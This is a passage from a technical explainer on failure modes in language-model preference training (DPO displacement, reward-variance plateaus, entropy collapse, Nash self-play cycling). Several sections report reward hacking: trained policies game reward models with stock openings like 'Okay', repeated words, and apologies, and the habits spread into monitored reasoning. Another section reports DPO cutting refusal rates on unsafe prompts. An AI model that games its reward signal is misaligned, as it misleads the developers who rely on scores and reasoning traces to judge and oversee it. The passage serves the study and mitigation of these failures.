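Pushing down A, the most likely token, spreads its probability among the alternatives. But pushing down D, which was already rare, raises A by 8 points, nearly all of them taken from B and C because D had almost no probability to lose. Mouiche and Bahi call this concentration on the most likely output the "squeezing effect". They reproduced it in a simple classifier with no language model.

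The two responses share the same text up to the first token where they differ, so at that token the update for the chosen response cancels this side effect. After that, their contexts differ and the cancellation fails. As a run continues, the model becomes less likely to produce the rejected responses, so more of the updates resemble the push on D. At β = 0.1, the weight on these updates shrinks slowly, as shown earlier.

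Early drops in the likelihood of chosen responses also tend to continue. In Pipano and colleagues' DPO run, 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely during the first pass through the training data became even less likely in each of the next three.

### Pairs that are too similar

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that displacement needs neither long responses nor a large dataset. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt, using one-word answers, and recorded how far the probability of the chosen word had fallen at its lowest point. The figures are averages over ten prompts.

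| Model | Chosen word | Rejected word | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | "No" with a space before it, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

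The first row is harmless because the model's answer still means yes. In the other rows, training the model to prefer one of two similar words raised the probability of words with a different or opposite meaning.

Razin and colleagues trace this to the model's word vectors. A word's logit is the inner product of its vector with a vector for the text so far. The DPO update moves the text vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two word vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remainder may point in an unwanted direction.

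Suppose one coordinate measures how negative a word is, with 1.5 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". Subtracting the value for "Never" from the value for "No" gives −0.5. A step in that direction changes the logits by −0.75 for "Never", −0.5 for "No" and +0.5 for "Yes". The loss improves because "No" has gained on "Never", but "Yes" has gained on both.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score. The model produces a vector, called a hidden embedding, at each token. Adding these up gives one vector for the chosen response, H⁺, and one for the rejected response, H⁻. The score is

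CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

The score predicts how much the chosen response's probability will fall, and computing it takes one pass of the model over the dataset, with no training. When Razin and colleagues trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the chosen responses' probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. An obvious alternative, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the falls.

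DPO can make a model comply with more unsafe prompts even when the training pairs favour refusals. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and labelled refusals as better than answers that complied. The model already refused most of these prompts, so more than 70% of pairs contained two refusals, and in those pairs a reward model picked the winner. DPO then reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Results on held-out prompts were similar.

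The pairs came from the model itself, so fresh samples don't prevent the fall if the two responses in a pair are nearly the same. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length, did prevent it. Adding a supervised term that directly raises the chosen response's probability also worked, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Filtering began to fail when more than about 15% of the pairs were kept, so it requires discarding most of the data. The experiment measured only refusals, and filtering may make a model less helpful, as it did in Xu and colleagues' safety experiment.

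Near-duplicates are common in ordinary preference data as well. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback in which both responses say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the chosen one adds that Dan is the protagonist. In another pair, both responses are the single word "Female". An exact duplicate has no effect in DPO because the two gradients cancel, but a near-duplicate leaves a small and possibly misleading difference. *DPO-Shift* also compares the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities for a supervised Llama 3 model. The two gradients pointed in broadly the same direction in 71.4% of test pairs, so pushing down the rejected response also tends to push down the chosen one.

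### When the fall is harmless

Rafailov and colleagues argue that some fall in the chosen responses' probability is normal, and even necessary. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. If the reference model has learned to write responses like these, then on average over the chosen responses

log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This KL divergence averages over the reference model's responses, so its arguments are in the opposite order from those of the usual penalty. It can't be negative, so any change to the policy lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. A policy that improves on the reference model has to give more probability to some responses that the reference model seldom wrote, which leaves less for the others. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the square root of this divergence, quality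 again rose at first and then declined.

The argument can't cover every case, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had no supervised training on the chosen answers. But they agree that displacement is often benign, since DPO regularly improves general chat models in which it probably occurs. A fall of 5 nats over a 200-token response makes each token only 2.5% less likely on average, and the model may simply be wording the same answer differently. Whether displacement is harmful depends on which responses become more likely, and we can find that out only by sampling from the policy.

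### Longer answers

DPO also tends to make responses longer as training continues. Rafailov and colleagues cite work by Park and others in which length kept growing after the true win rate had stopped improving. This comes partly from the data, since raters and reward models often favour longer responses.

Length matters in DPO because, as explained earlier, a long response has more tokens over which to build up a log-ratio. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) argues that the loss itself adds to the problem, because its derivative with respect to each response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. A long response has a tiny probability, so its derivative is huge. The derivative is correct, but training changes the weights, not the probabilities directly. The gradient of a probability with respect to the weights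 is proportional to the probability, so the two factors cancel, and the update gives equal weight to the chosen and rejected log-probabilities.

LD-DPO reduces the influence of the extra tokens in the longer response. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200, it multiplies the log-probabilities of the last 100 chosen tokens by a factor α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, those 100 tokens count half as much. In tests on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, LD-DPO produced responses 10–40% shorter than DPO's and scored better on chat benchmarks.

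Correcting for length does not prevent the decline, however. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, quality still rose and then fell, and the decline may even have been steeper. At low KL divergences, the model trained with the penalty did worse than the one trained without it.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the implicit reward could be explained by response length at each checkpoint. The share was larger for the smallest model and for runs that had stayed close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one held close to the reference model, relies on simple features such as length. Runs that can move further from the reference model rely less on length, yet they decline most. Length is therefore only one of the features that DPO can exaggerate, and removing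 its influence leaves the others.

### Changing the loss or adding models

Mouiche and Bahi compared several modified losses on their small Pythia model. The numbers are average changes in log-probability, except the margin, which is the change for the chosen response minus the change for the rejected one.

| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
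| DPO after an extended supervised stage | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Yang and colleagues' DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a constant slightly below 1. In their own tests on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B, this largely prevented displacement but made the margin smaller. It barely helped here, however. Cal-DPO pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets, which limits the margin, as IPO also does.

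Gate-DPO, Mouiche and Bahi's own method, weakens the push on a rejected response once that response is already unlikely. The strength of the push depends on the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The push keeps 99% of its strength when the mean is 20%, half at 10%, and 8% at 5%. IPO and Gate-DPO reach the same margin, but unrelated responses lose far more probability with IPO, so the margin is a poor measure of the damage. Gate-DPO also reduced displacement in two 7-billion-parameter models, and judges tended to prefer its responses to those of the ungated methods. These runs made five or six passes over the data, though, and a developer who makes one pass would have less damage to prevent.

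Pipano and colleagues proved that the DPO loss is the same whether the KL penalty covers all responses or only the rated ones. A response's own term in the KL divergence, π · log(π/π_ref), is lowest when π is 37% of π_ref rather than equal to it. If the penalty covers only the rated responses, and some unrated response has at least as high a reward as any rated one, the best policy therefore cuts every rated response to 37% of its reference probability or less. Their method, SquaredPO, replaces this term with one that is lowest when π equals π_ref. This in effect divides each response's β by π/π_ref, so a response that has lost half its probability gets twice the β.

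The earlier table shows that SquaredPO did not decline over four passes. But its win rate stayed within a point or so of 50%, so it didn't measurably improve on the starting model. Pipano and colleagues used settings chosen for DPO and tested win rates on one model and one dataset. This is good evidence that the new loss prevents harm, but not yet that it lets training stay useful for longer.

Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, does show a gain. It splits the pairs into two or more groups, trains a separate adapter on each, and gives a response roughly the lowest probability that any of the resulting policies assigns it. Suppose one policy assigns a strange response a probability of 40% and a sound one 30%, while another assigns them 1% and 25%. The minimums are 1% and 25%, so the sound response becomes far more likely than the strange one. Policies trained on different pairs are likely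 to assign similar probabilities to responses the data support and different probabilities to other responses.

| Win rate against the starting model, best checkpoint | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

χPO adds a penalty that grows faster than the KL divergence when a response becomes much more likely than under the reference model. Its guarantee against over-optimisation assumes that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset, which is not true of UltraFeedback. PEPO needs no such assumption, but its proof covers only a finite table of prompts and responses. It also moves some of the cost from training to use, because every adapter has to run for each generated token. Sampling from the exact minimum over whole responses took about 80 hours for an evaluation that the token-by-token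 approximation finished in little more than one.

Two papers from September 2026 change where the training signal comes from. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) finds that much of iterative DPO's advantage comes from its explicit preference model. Its method first trains such a model, then trains the policy to match the model's estimated probabilities on fixed data. This performed about as well as iterative DPO with 42% less training time. It probably works because an estimate of 80% gives the policy a finite margin to aim for, while a single label favours an ever-wider one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) deals with pairs that are too similar or too noisy for the DPO loss. Its method tests small perturbations and favours those that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected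 one less likely, so a wider margin alone is not enough.

### Signs to log

Most DPO software records the loss, the ranking accuracy and the margin. These can reveal a bug or a learning rate that is far too high, but all three can keep improving while the policy gets worse. The quantities below are more informative.

| What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of held-out chosen and rejected responses, separately | Both fall, and the chosen one is still falling late in the run |
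| Log-probabilities of unrelated but reasonable responses | They fall nearly as fast as the rejected ones |
| KL divergence from the original model, measured on fresh samples | It keeps rising while the win rate is flat |
| Win rate of fresh samples against the starting model, from a separate judge | It drops by more than the sampling error |
| Length of fresh samples | It grows without a gain in win rate |
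| Rates of important behaviours, such as refusing unsafe requests | They move in the opposite direction from the labels |
| CHES scores, before training starts | Many pairs score high, especially pairs with two refusals |

The first checks should come well before the run is a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, because a run with a small β may have peaked by then. With a few hundred prompts per check, a drop of two or three points in the win rate could be noise, but a drop that persists over several checkpoints while the KL divergence rises probably isn't.

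## Why policy-gradient runs flatten and then decline

A policy-gradient run can fail in two ways. It can stop improving because its updates have become too small or too erratic to help, in which case the reward model's score goes flat. It can also produce worse responses while that score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the score will miss the decline.

### When responses earn nearly equal rewards

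The REINFORCE gradient weights each response by its advantage. If the policy's likely responses all receive nearly the same reward, their advantages are close to zero, and so is the gradient.

Suppose a prompt has one good response, with a reward of 1, and one bad response, with a reward of 0. The policy produces the good one with probability p and has one adjustable logit for each. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the good response's logit is then p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the reward. It is about 0.01 when p is 1%, 0.25 when p is 50%, and about 0.01 again when p is 99%. Learning is therefore slow when the policy rarely produces the good response, fastest when it produces both equally often, and slow again when it almost always produces the good one, so a reward curve that flattens near p = 99% is a sign of successful training.

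For any policy, the size of a prompt's gradient is at most the standard deviation of the reward times the root-mean-square size of ∇log π. Halving the gaps between rewards therefore halves this limit.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a small gradient at the start can't quickly grow into a large one, because the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with it. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the initial reward variance. With a thousandth of the variance, this minimum time is ten times as long. This holds for both the true reward and the proxy, however accurate the reward model is. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still score the responses so similarly that the policy hardly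 changes.

Razin and colleagues tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO. A stronger reward model supplied the true reward and labelled the training pairs for five proxy reward models. The proxies differed in how many prompts had pairs sampled from the starting policy rather than taken from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between true rewards without changing their order. They put all the rewards on the same scale.

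| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half the pairs from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised true quality much more slowly than the less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward. The gain in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them built to make this point, so the exact values mean little.

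High reward variance helps the policy change quickly, but the reward model's accuracy determines whether those changes raise the true reward. In longer runs, true reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on a proxy than when it was trained on the true reward, and could then fall. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models with several starting policies. The reward model that gave the highest variance for every policy also produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in true reward. The best reward model differed between starting policies, so leaderboard rank alone isn't enough to choose one. A developer can check the variance before training by scoring several of the policy's own responses to each of a few hundred prompts.

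### Dividing by the spread magnifies errors

GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which keeps its advantages the same size when the gaps between rewards shrink. But real scores also contain errors. The table shows the earlier rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 and a version with gaps a hundredth as large, with the same errors added to both: +0.05, −0.01, +0.02 and −0.04.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
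|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps: true reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Score with error | 1.05 | 1.99 | 3.02 | 5.96 |
| RLOO advantage | −2.61 | −1.35 | 0.02 | 3.94 |
| GRPO advantage | −1.06 | −0.55 | 0.01 | 1.60 |
| Narrow gaps: true reward | 3.01 | 3.02 | 3.03 | 3.06 |
| Score with error | 3.06 | 3.01 | 3.05 | 3.02 |
| RLOO advantage | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| GRPO advantage | 1.21 | −1.21 | 0.73 | −0.73 |

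The errors hardly matter when the gaps are wide, but with narrow gaps both methods raise the probability of the worst response and lower that of the best. GRPO does so with advantages about 36 times as large as the other method's.

The effect doesn't depend on these particular numbers. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers a group of eight responses in which seven tie and one scores slightly higher. However small the difference, GRPO gives the higher-scoring response an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, the same values it would give if one answer were right and seven wrong. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the unavoidable squared error in GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so halving the gaps between rewards while the noise stays the same quadruples this error.

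*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compared GRPO with and without the division, using a Bradley–Terry reward model. The version without it won more comparisons on two chat benchmarks and produced more varied responses. With sparse, noise-free rewards, the division made little difference.

The problem gets worse as training goes on. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) found that late in a run, when a prompt's responses have become more alike, reward models often give them nearly identical scores. RLOO then slows down, while GRPO keeps making full-sized updates in directions that may be largely arbitrary.

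A reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so "noise" is a slightly misleading word for its errors. Errors unrelated to any recurring feature of the text average out over many prompts, but errors tied to a feature, such as a particular opening word, point the same way on every prompt and add up. Early in a run, real differences in quality can outweigh these errors. Once the responses are about equally good, such features may account for most of the remaining differences in score. Training then amplifies those features, which can turn a plateau in quality into a decline.

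### Loss of entropy

A policy may also stop improving because it no longer generates anything new. Entropy measures how spread out its choices are. The entropy of a single token choice is −Σ p · log p, summed over the vocabulary, so a choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats and one split 99 to 1 has 0.06.

Low entropy can stall a run in two ways. If the policy generates the same response to a prompt 95% of the time, four samples are all identical 81% of the time, and identical samples have advantages of zero. The policy also rarely generates unusual responses that might be better.

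Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in training whenever they did nothing to prevent it. They fitted accuracy R to entropy H with the equation

R = −a · e^H + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. Accuracy can't exceed b − a, which it reaches when no entropy is left. Whatever the constants, a fall from 0.5 to 0.1 nats brings 84% of the improvement available between 0.5 nats and zero. *Entropy Collapse*, a set of notes on the paper, gives a figure from the runs: the first 200 steps used up 73% of the entropy and produced 76% of the total gain.

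Entropy falls because most successful tokens were already likely. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, for an entropy of 0.90 nats. Raising the first token's logit by 0.5 lowers the entropy to 0.76, while raising the third's by 0.5 increases it to 0.97. The policy samples the first token six times as often as the third, so the first has more chances to be reinforced. Cui and colleagues express this as a covariance between a token's probability and the change in its logit, which stayed mostly positive throughout training.

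All this evidence comes from math and coding problems with verifiable rewards. The equation relates entropy to the share of correct answers, and nobody has shown that it holds for a learned preference reward.

Even for mathematics, entropy is an unreliable guide to performance. In support of the theory, the verl training library's *Recipe* (2025) reports that restraining the tokens with the highest covariance raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score across seven benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2, though a 7-billion-parameter model gained only two points. But *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that a looser clipping limit prevented entropy collapse without preventing a later stall. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) concludes from its own theory that changes in entropy are not directly related to performance.

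In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of MATH500, a set of competition math problems. In the same paper, a model of the same size collapsed when trained with Clip-Cov, one of Cui and colleagues' methods for preserving entropy. Its accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, as responses grew until they hit the length limit and almost none contained a final answer. Almost every attempt then failed, so the rewards were nearly all equal and gave the policy little signal for recovering.

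The evidence is more limited for learned preference rewards. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that falling response diversity held back PPO training. The trained policy was only about as good as sampling five responses from the supervised model and keeping the one that the reward model ranked highest. The best-of-n formula puts that selection at just 0.8 nats of KL divergence from the supervised model, so PPO training gained very little for the effort it took.

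### Finding the cause of a plateau

A developer can usually narrow down the cause by sampling several responses to each of a few dozen prompts and reading them next to their scores.

| Likely cause | Scores for one prompt | The responses |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is close to the optimum for its β | They differ, but the KL penalty offsets the differences | Still varied |
| The reward model can't tell the responses apart | Nearly equal | Differ in ways that a careful reader notices |
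| The policy has lost entropy | Nearly equal | Nearly identical |
| Every attempt fails | Equal and low | Wrong, cut off or incoherent |

In the first case, the run has optimized the objective it was given. In the second, switching from RLOO to GRPO would bring the updates back to their earlier size but would not recover the missing information.

### Rising scores and worse answers

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear decline in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which was trained for 200 steps on each of two tasks, with 16 responses to each of 32 prompts per step. The training used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, so the amplified errors described above can't explain the decline.

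In the first task, the model acted as a counsellor and wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient. The reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. Baldo and colleagues measured quality separately with MindEval, a benchmark in which the model talks to 50 simulated patients and another model rates each conversation from 1 to 6. In the second task, the model wrote short stories. The reward model had learned from people's preferences between stories, and they measured quality with EQ-Bench, a creative-writing benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

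| | Counselling: best checkpoint | Counselling: step 200 | Stories: best checkpoint | Stories: step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When the model trained on the reward model alone, the proxy reward kept rising in both tasks while response quality peaked and then fell. The runs with penalties, explained below, ended with lower proxy rewards but better responses.

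MindEval averages five criteria, and about half of the decline came from the one for natural, unformulaic replies. Its score fell from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to 2.52 over the last 50 steps, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

The decline also appears in the scores that two other models gave the same counselling conversations, which fell from 3.85 to 3.54 and from 3.90 to 3.36. But no people rated the responses, and only one model judged the stories. Each condition also seems to have been run only once. Picking the best checkpoint afterwards exaggerates the fall a little, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. Outsiders can't repeat the counselling experiment, since its conversations and reward model are private.

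### How stock phrases spread

During the counselling run, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Replies also grew longer and often ended by offering the patient a choice of two topics. When one patient said that all they could do was pray, the reply began "Okay, I hear you", summarised the patient's troubles and offered two topics to choose from. The model trained with penalties instead asked what the patient was praying for. In the writing run, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

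A small bonus is enough to spread a phrase this far. Suppose replies opening with "Okay" score 0.1 higher than otherwise similar ones, and β is 0.03, the value Ahmadian and colleagues used for summaries. The exact solution of the penalised objective multiplies the odds of that opening by exp(0.1/0.03), or about 28. If 1% of replies opened with "Okay" before training, 22% would do so at that solution. A bonus of 0.2 would raise the share to 89%.

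Stock phrases are also easier to learn than real improvements. A better answer to one patient may be useless to the next, so the policy has to learn many separate improvements. A fixed opening such as "Okay" raises the reward on every prompt, so all the updates push in the same direction. The reward model scores each reply separately, so it cannot penalize an opening for being repeated across replies.

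Baldo and colleagues tested whether longer conversations would solve this. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones as context, so it could have penalized repetition within a conversation. Quality still rose and then fell while the proxy reward climbed.

The habits even spread to the reasoning that the policy writes before each story, although the reward model scores only the story. The share of these reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the online forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. This matters for safety because researchers read such reasoning to monitor what a model is doing.

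ChatGPT users saw something similar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The habit did not show up as a falling test score or an unusual training metric. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A reward used to train the optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and later training spread the habit to other modes.

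### Retraining the reward model

The obvious way to repair a reward model with known flaws is to train it on examples of them. Baldo and colleagues had a list of the flaws and thousands of responses that showed them. They built about 15,000 new pairs for the counselling task. In each pair, the chosen response had a high score and none of the listed flaws, and the rejected response had at least one. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples, retrained the reward model and started a new run.

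Quality again rose and then fell while the proxy reward increased. Baldo and colleagues report that the policy now exploited the reward model mostly through different behaviours. One new flaw was ending a conversation with a curt "Night." Many of the original flaws were forms of padding, so the corrective pairs may have caused the reward model to overrate short replies.

The repair replaced some flaws with new ones, but others appeared in both runs: asking several questions at once, repeating the patient's words at length and over-explaining the clinical reasons for a suggestion. This was one attempt with one kind of corrective pair, so it doesn't show that retraining always fails. Christiano and colleagues avoided some exploits by collecting new human comparisons throughout training, whereas here the old reward model helped select the chosen responses and could pass on its remaining errors.

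### Why fresh samples find errors that a test set misses

The original reward model ranked 78.48% of its test pairs correctly and the retrained one 78.61%, but neither accuracy indicated what training would exploit.

A reward model's accuracy on a test set depends on how often each of its errors comes up in the test responses. Suppose one test response in a thousand opens with "Okay", and the reward model gets every comparison with such a response wrong. This lowers test accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. Once 60% of the policy's replies open that way, exactly one reply has the opening in 48% of the pairs drawn from them, so the same error affects nearly half of all comparisons even though the reward model hasn't changed.

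Training also works as a search for these errors. A run of 200 steps with 512 responses each produces 102,400 responses, and each update makes those the reward model overrates more common in later batches. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy as drifting toward kinds of responses that the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data has the same gaps, so it may not reveal these errors.

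A reward model can be much less accurate on the policy's own responses than on a standard dataset, even before the policy's training starts. Razin and colleagues trained a reward model without any pairs from the policy. It ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback's pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the starting policy. Reward models with this gap in accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

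Huang and colleagues describe a run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy came to apologise persistently, and the run collapsed. They illustrate this single case but do not say how common apologies were in the preference data. Because an apology is often appropriate, a test set could easily contain many pairs in which the apologetic response is better. Such pairs would count towards the reward model's accuracy and hide the flaw.

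Hacked and normal responses produced different activations in the policy, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Huang and colleagues sorted responses to test prompts by hand and compared their activations. The average similarity was 0.67 between two hacked responses, 0.75 between two normal ones, and 0.45 between a hacked response and a normal one. A monitor might be able to use this difference to detect a hack, but it would first need examples of that hack.

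### Penalties written during the run

Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, looks for errors in the policy's latest responses. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 responses from the previous batch along with their scores. It looks for flaws that the high-scoring responses share, and can add one new penalty to a list. The flaw has to appear in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every training response against the whole list, and the reward becomes

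R(y) = r(y) − 0.5 × (number of penalties that y triggers)

A penalty stays on the list until none of the sampled responses triggers it. The large model runs in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for it.

The method found 20 flaws in counselling and 15 in the stories. It first listed padding and circular dialogue, and later added flaws such as villains who abandon their beliefs after one short speech. The share of replies opening with "Okay" grew just as it had without penalties until the method added a penalty for that opening. At the end of training, replies averaged more than four of the listed flaws in the run without penalties and fewer than two in the run with penalties.

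The penalties reduced the decline but did not remove it. Quality still fell from a peak of 3.92 to 3.80 in counselling and from 62.1 to 60.5 in the stories. The fairest comparison is with stopping the ordinary counselling run at its best checkpoint, which the run with penalties beat by an average of 0.15 points over the last 50 steps. About half of this gain came from the criterion for natural language, which largely measures what the penalties target. The gains on the other four criteria ranged from 0.03 to 0.19 points.

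GLM 5.2 also served as the benchmark judge, so it could have favoured responses that avoid the flaws it had listed. The two other judges found a similar or larger advantage in counselling, which largely removes this concern for that task but not for the stories. Each run trained on a single task, and a broader mix of prompts could make shared flaws harder to spot in 32 responses. Checking every response also takes more compute. The method reacts only to flaws that have already appeared in several responses, so each exploit can spread for some time before it is penalised.

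## Why Nash training cycles or stalls

In self-play, the policy is its own opponent, so every update also changes the opponent. When preferences form a cycle, the policy can go round that cycle indefinitely and drift further from the Nash equilibrium each time, even if the preference model is perfect.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose a prompt has three responses called rock, paper and scissors, which beat one another as in the game. The equilibrium writes each a third of the time. The exact self-play update, which SPPO approximates, is

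π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))

With η = 2, this multiplies rock's probability by exp(scissors' share − paper's share) before rescaling, and the probabilities of paper and scissors change in the same way. The table starts close to the equilibrium and shows the policy each time one response's probability reaches a peak. The last two columns give the win rate of the strongest possible opponent, first against the current policy and then against the average of all the policies so far.

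| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Strongest opponent against this policy | Strongest opponent against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 27.6% | 45.2% | 27.2% | 58.8% | 54.3% |
| 8 | 22.2% | 24.1% | 53.7% | 64.8% | 53.8% |
| 13 | 66.8% | 21.0% | 12.1% | 77.4% | 52.4% |
| 17 | 11.6% | 79.9% | 8.5% | 84.2% | 54.2% |
| 23 | 5.3% | 4.6% | 90.2% | 92.8% | 54.2% |

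Extra rock makes paper the best reply, and extra paper then favours scissors. Each peak is higher than the last. After 23 updates, an opponent that always writes rock wins 92.8% of the time against the latest policy. The average of the 24 policies is still 28% rock, 36% paper and 36% scissors.

The outward drift is unavoidable with this update. Each step increases the KL divergence between the even mixture and the policy by the logarithm of the average of exp(η · (P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)) over the policy's own responses. The exponent averages zero and the exponential function curves upwards, so the logarithm is positive unless every response has the same win rate. A smaller η slows the drift but does not stop it. Near the equilibrium, one turn takes 12 updates at η = 2 and multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 5.6, while at η = 0.2 it takes 109 updates and multiplies the distance by 1.2.

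*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) simulated several published methods on a similar game with less one-sided preferences. Iterative IPO and SPPO both cycled. Each round of iterative DPO produced a policy that almost always wrote one response. The next round's comparisons favoured whichever response beat it, so training jumped from one such policy to another. INPO, which keeps a KL penalty, converged, but not to the game's true equilibrium.

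### Why the average is little help

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* that the average of SPPO's policies approaches the equilibrium at a rate of one over the square root of the number of rounds. A variant in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which lets the preference model change during training, has the same kind of guarantee.

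Using the average policy would require storing every past policy, but developers normally keep only the last one, which is the worst in the table. Munos and colleagues also tried using a running average of past weights as the opponent. This needs only one extra model, but averaging weights only approximates averaging the policies' probabilities.

Real training doesn't follow the exact update closely, however. Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000, so the target log-probability for a response that wins 60% of its comparisons is 100 nats above its previous value. A round of training at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ is unlikely to come close to that target. Because the learning rate and the length of the round limit the step more than η does, the game is useful for showing how training can fail, but not for predicting when it will.

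### Ways to damp the motion

The next table compares four remedies on rock, paper, scissors at η = 2. It shows how much each update changes the policy's distance from the equilibrium, measured in log-probabilities, when the policy is close to the even mixture. The reference model writes all three responses equally often.

| Method | Change in distance per update | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | +15% | None |
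| KL penalty, τ = 0.1 | −1% | Moves the equilibrium towards the reference model |
| Nash-MD's mixture opponent, τ = 0.1 | −8% | The same, plus running two models to sample the opponent |
| Extragradient | −12% | Two rounds of sampling and training per update |
| Exact proximal-point step | −13% | A whole game to solve per update |

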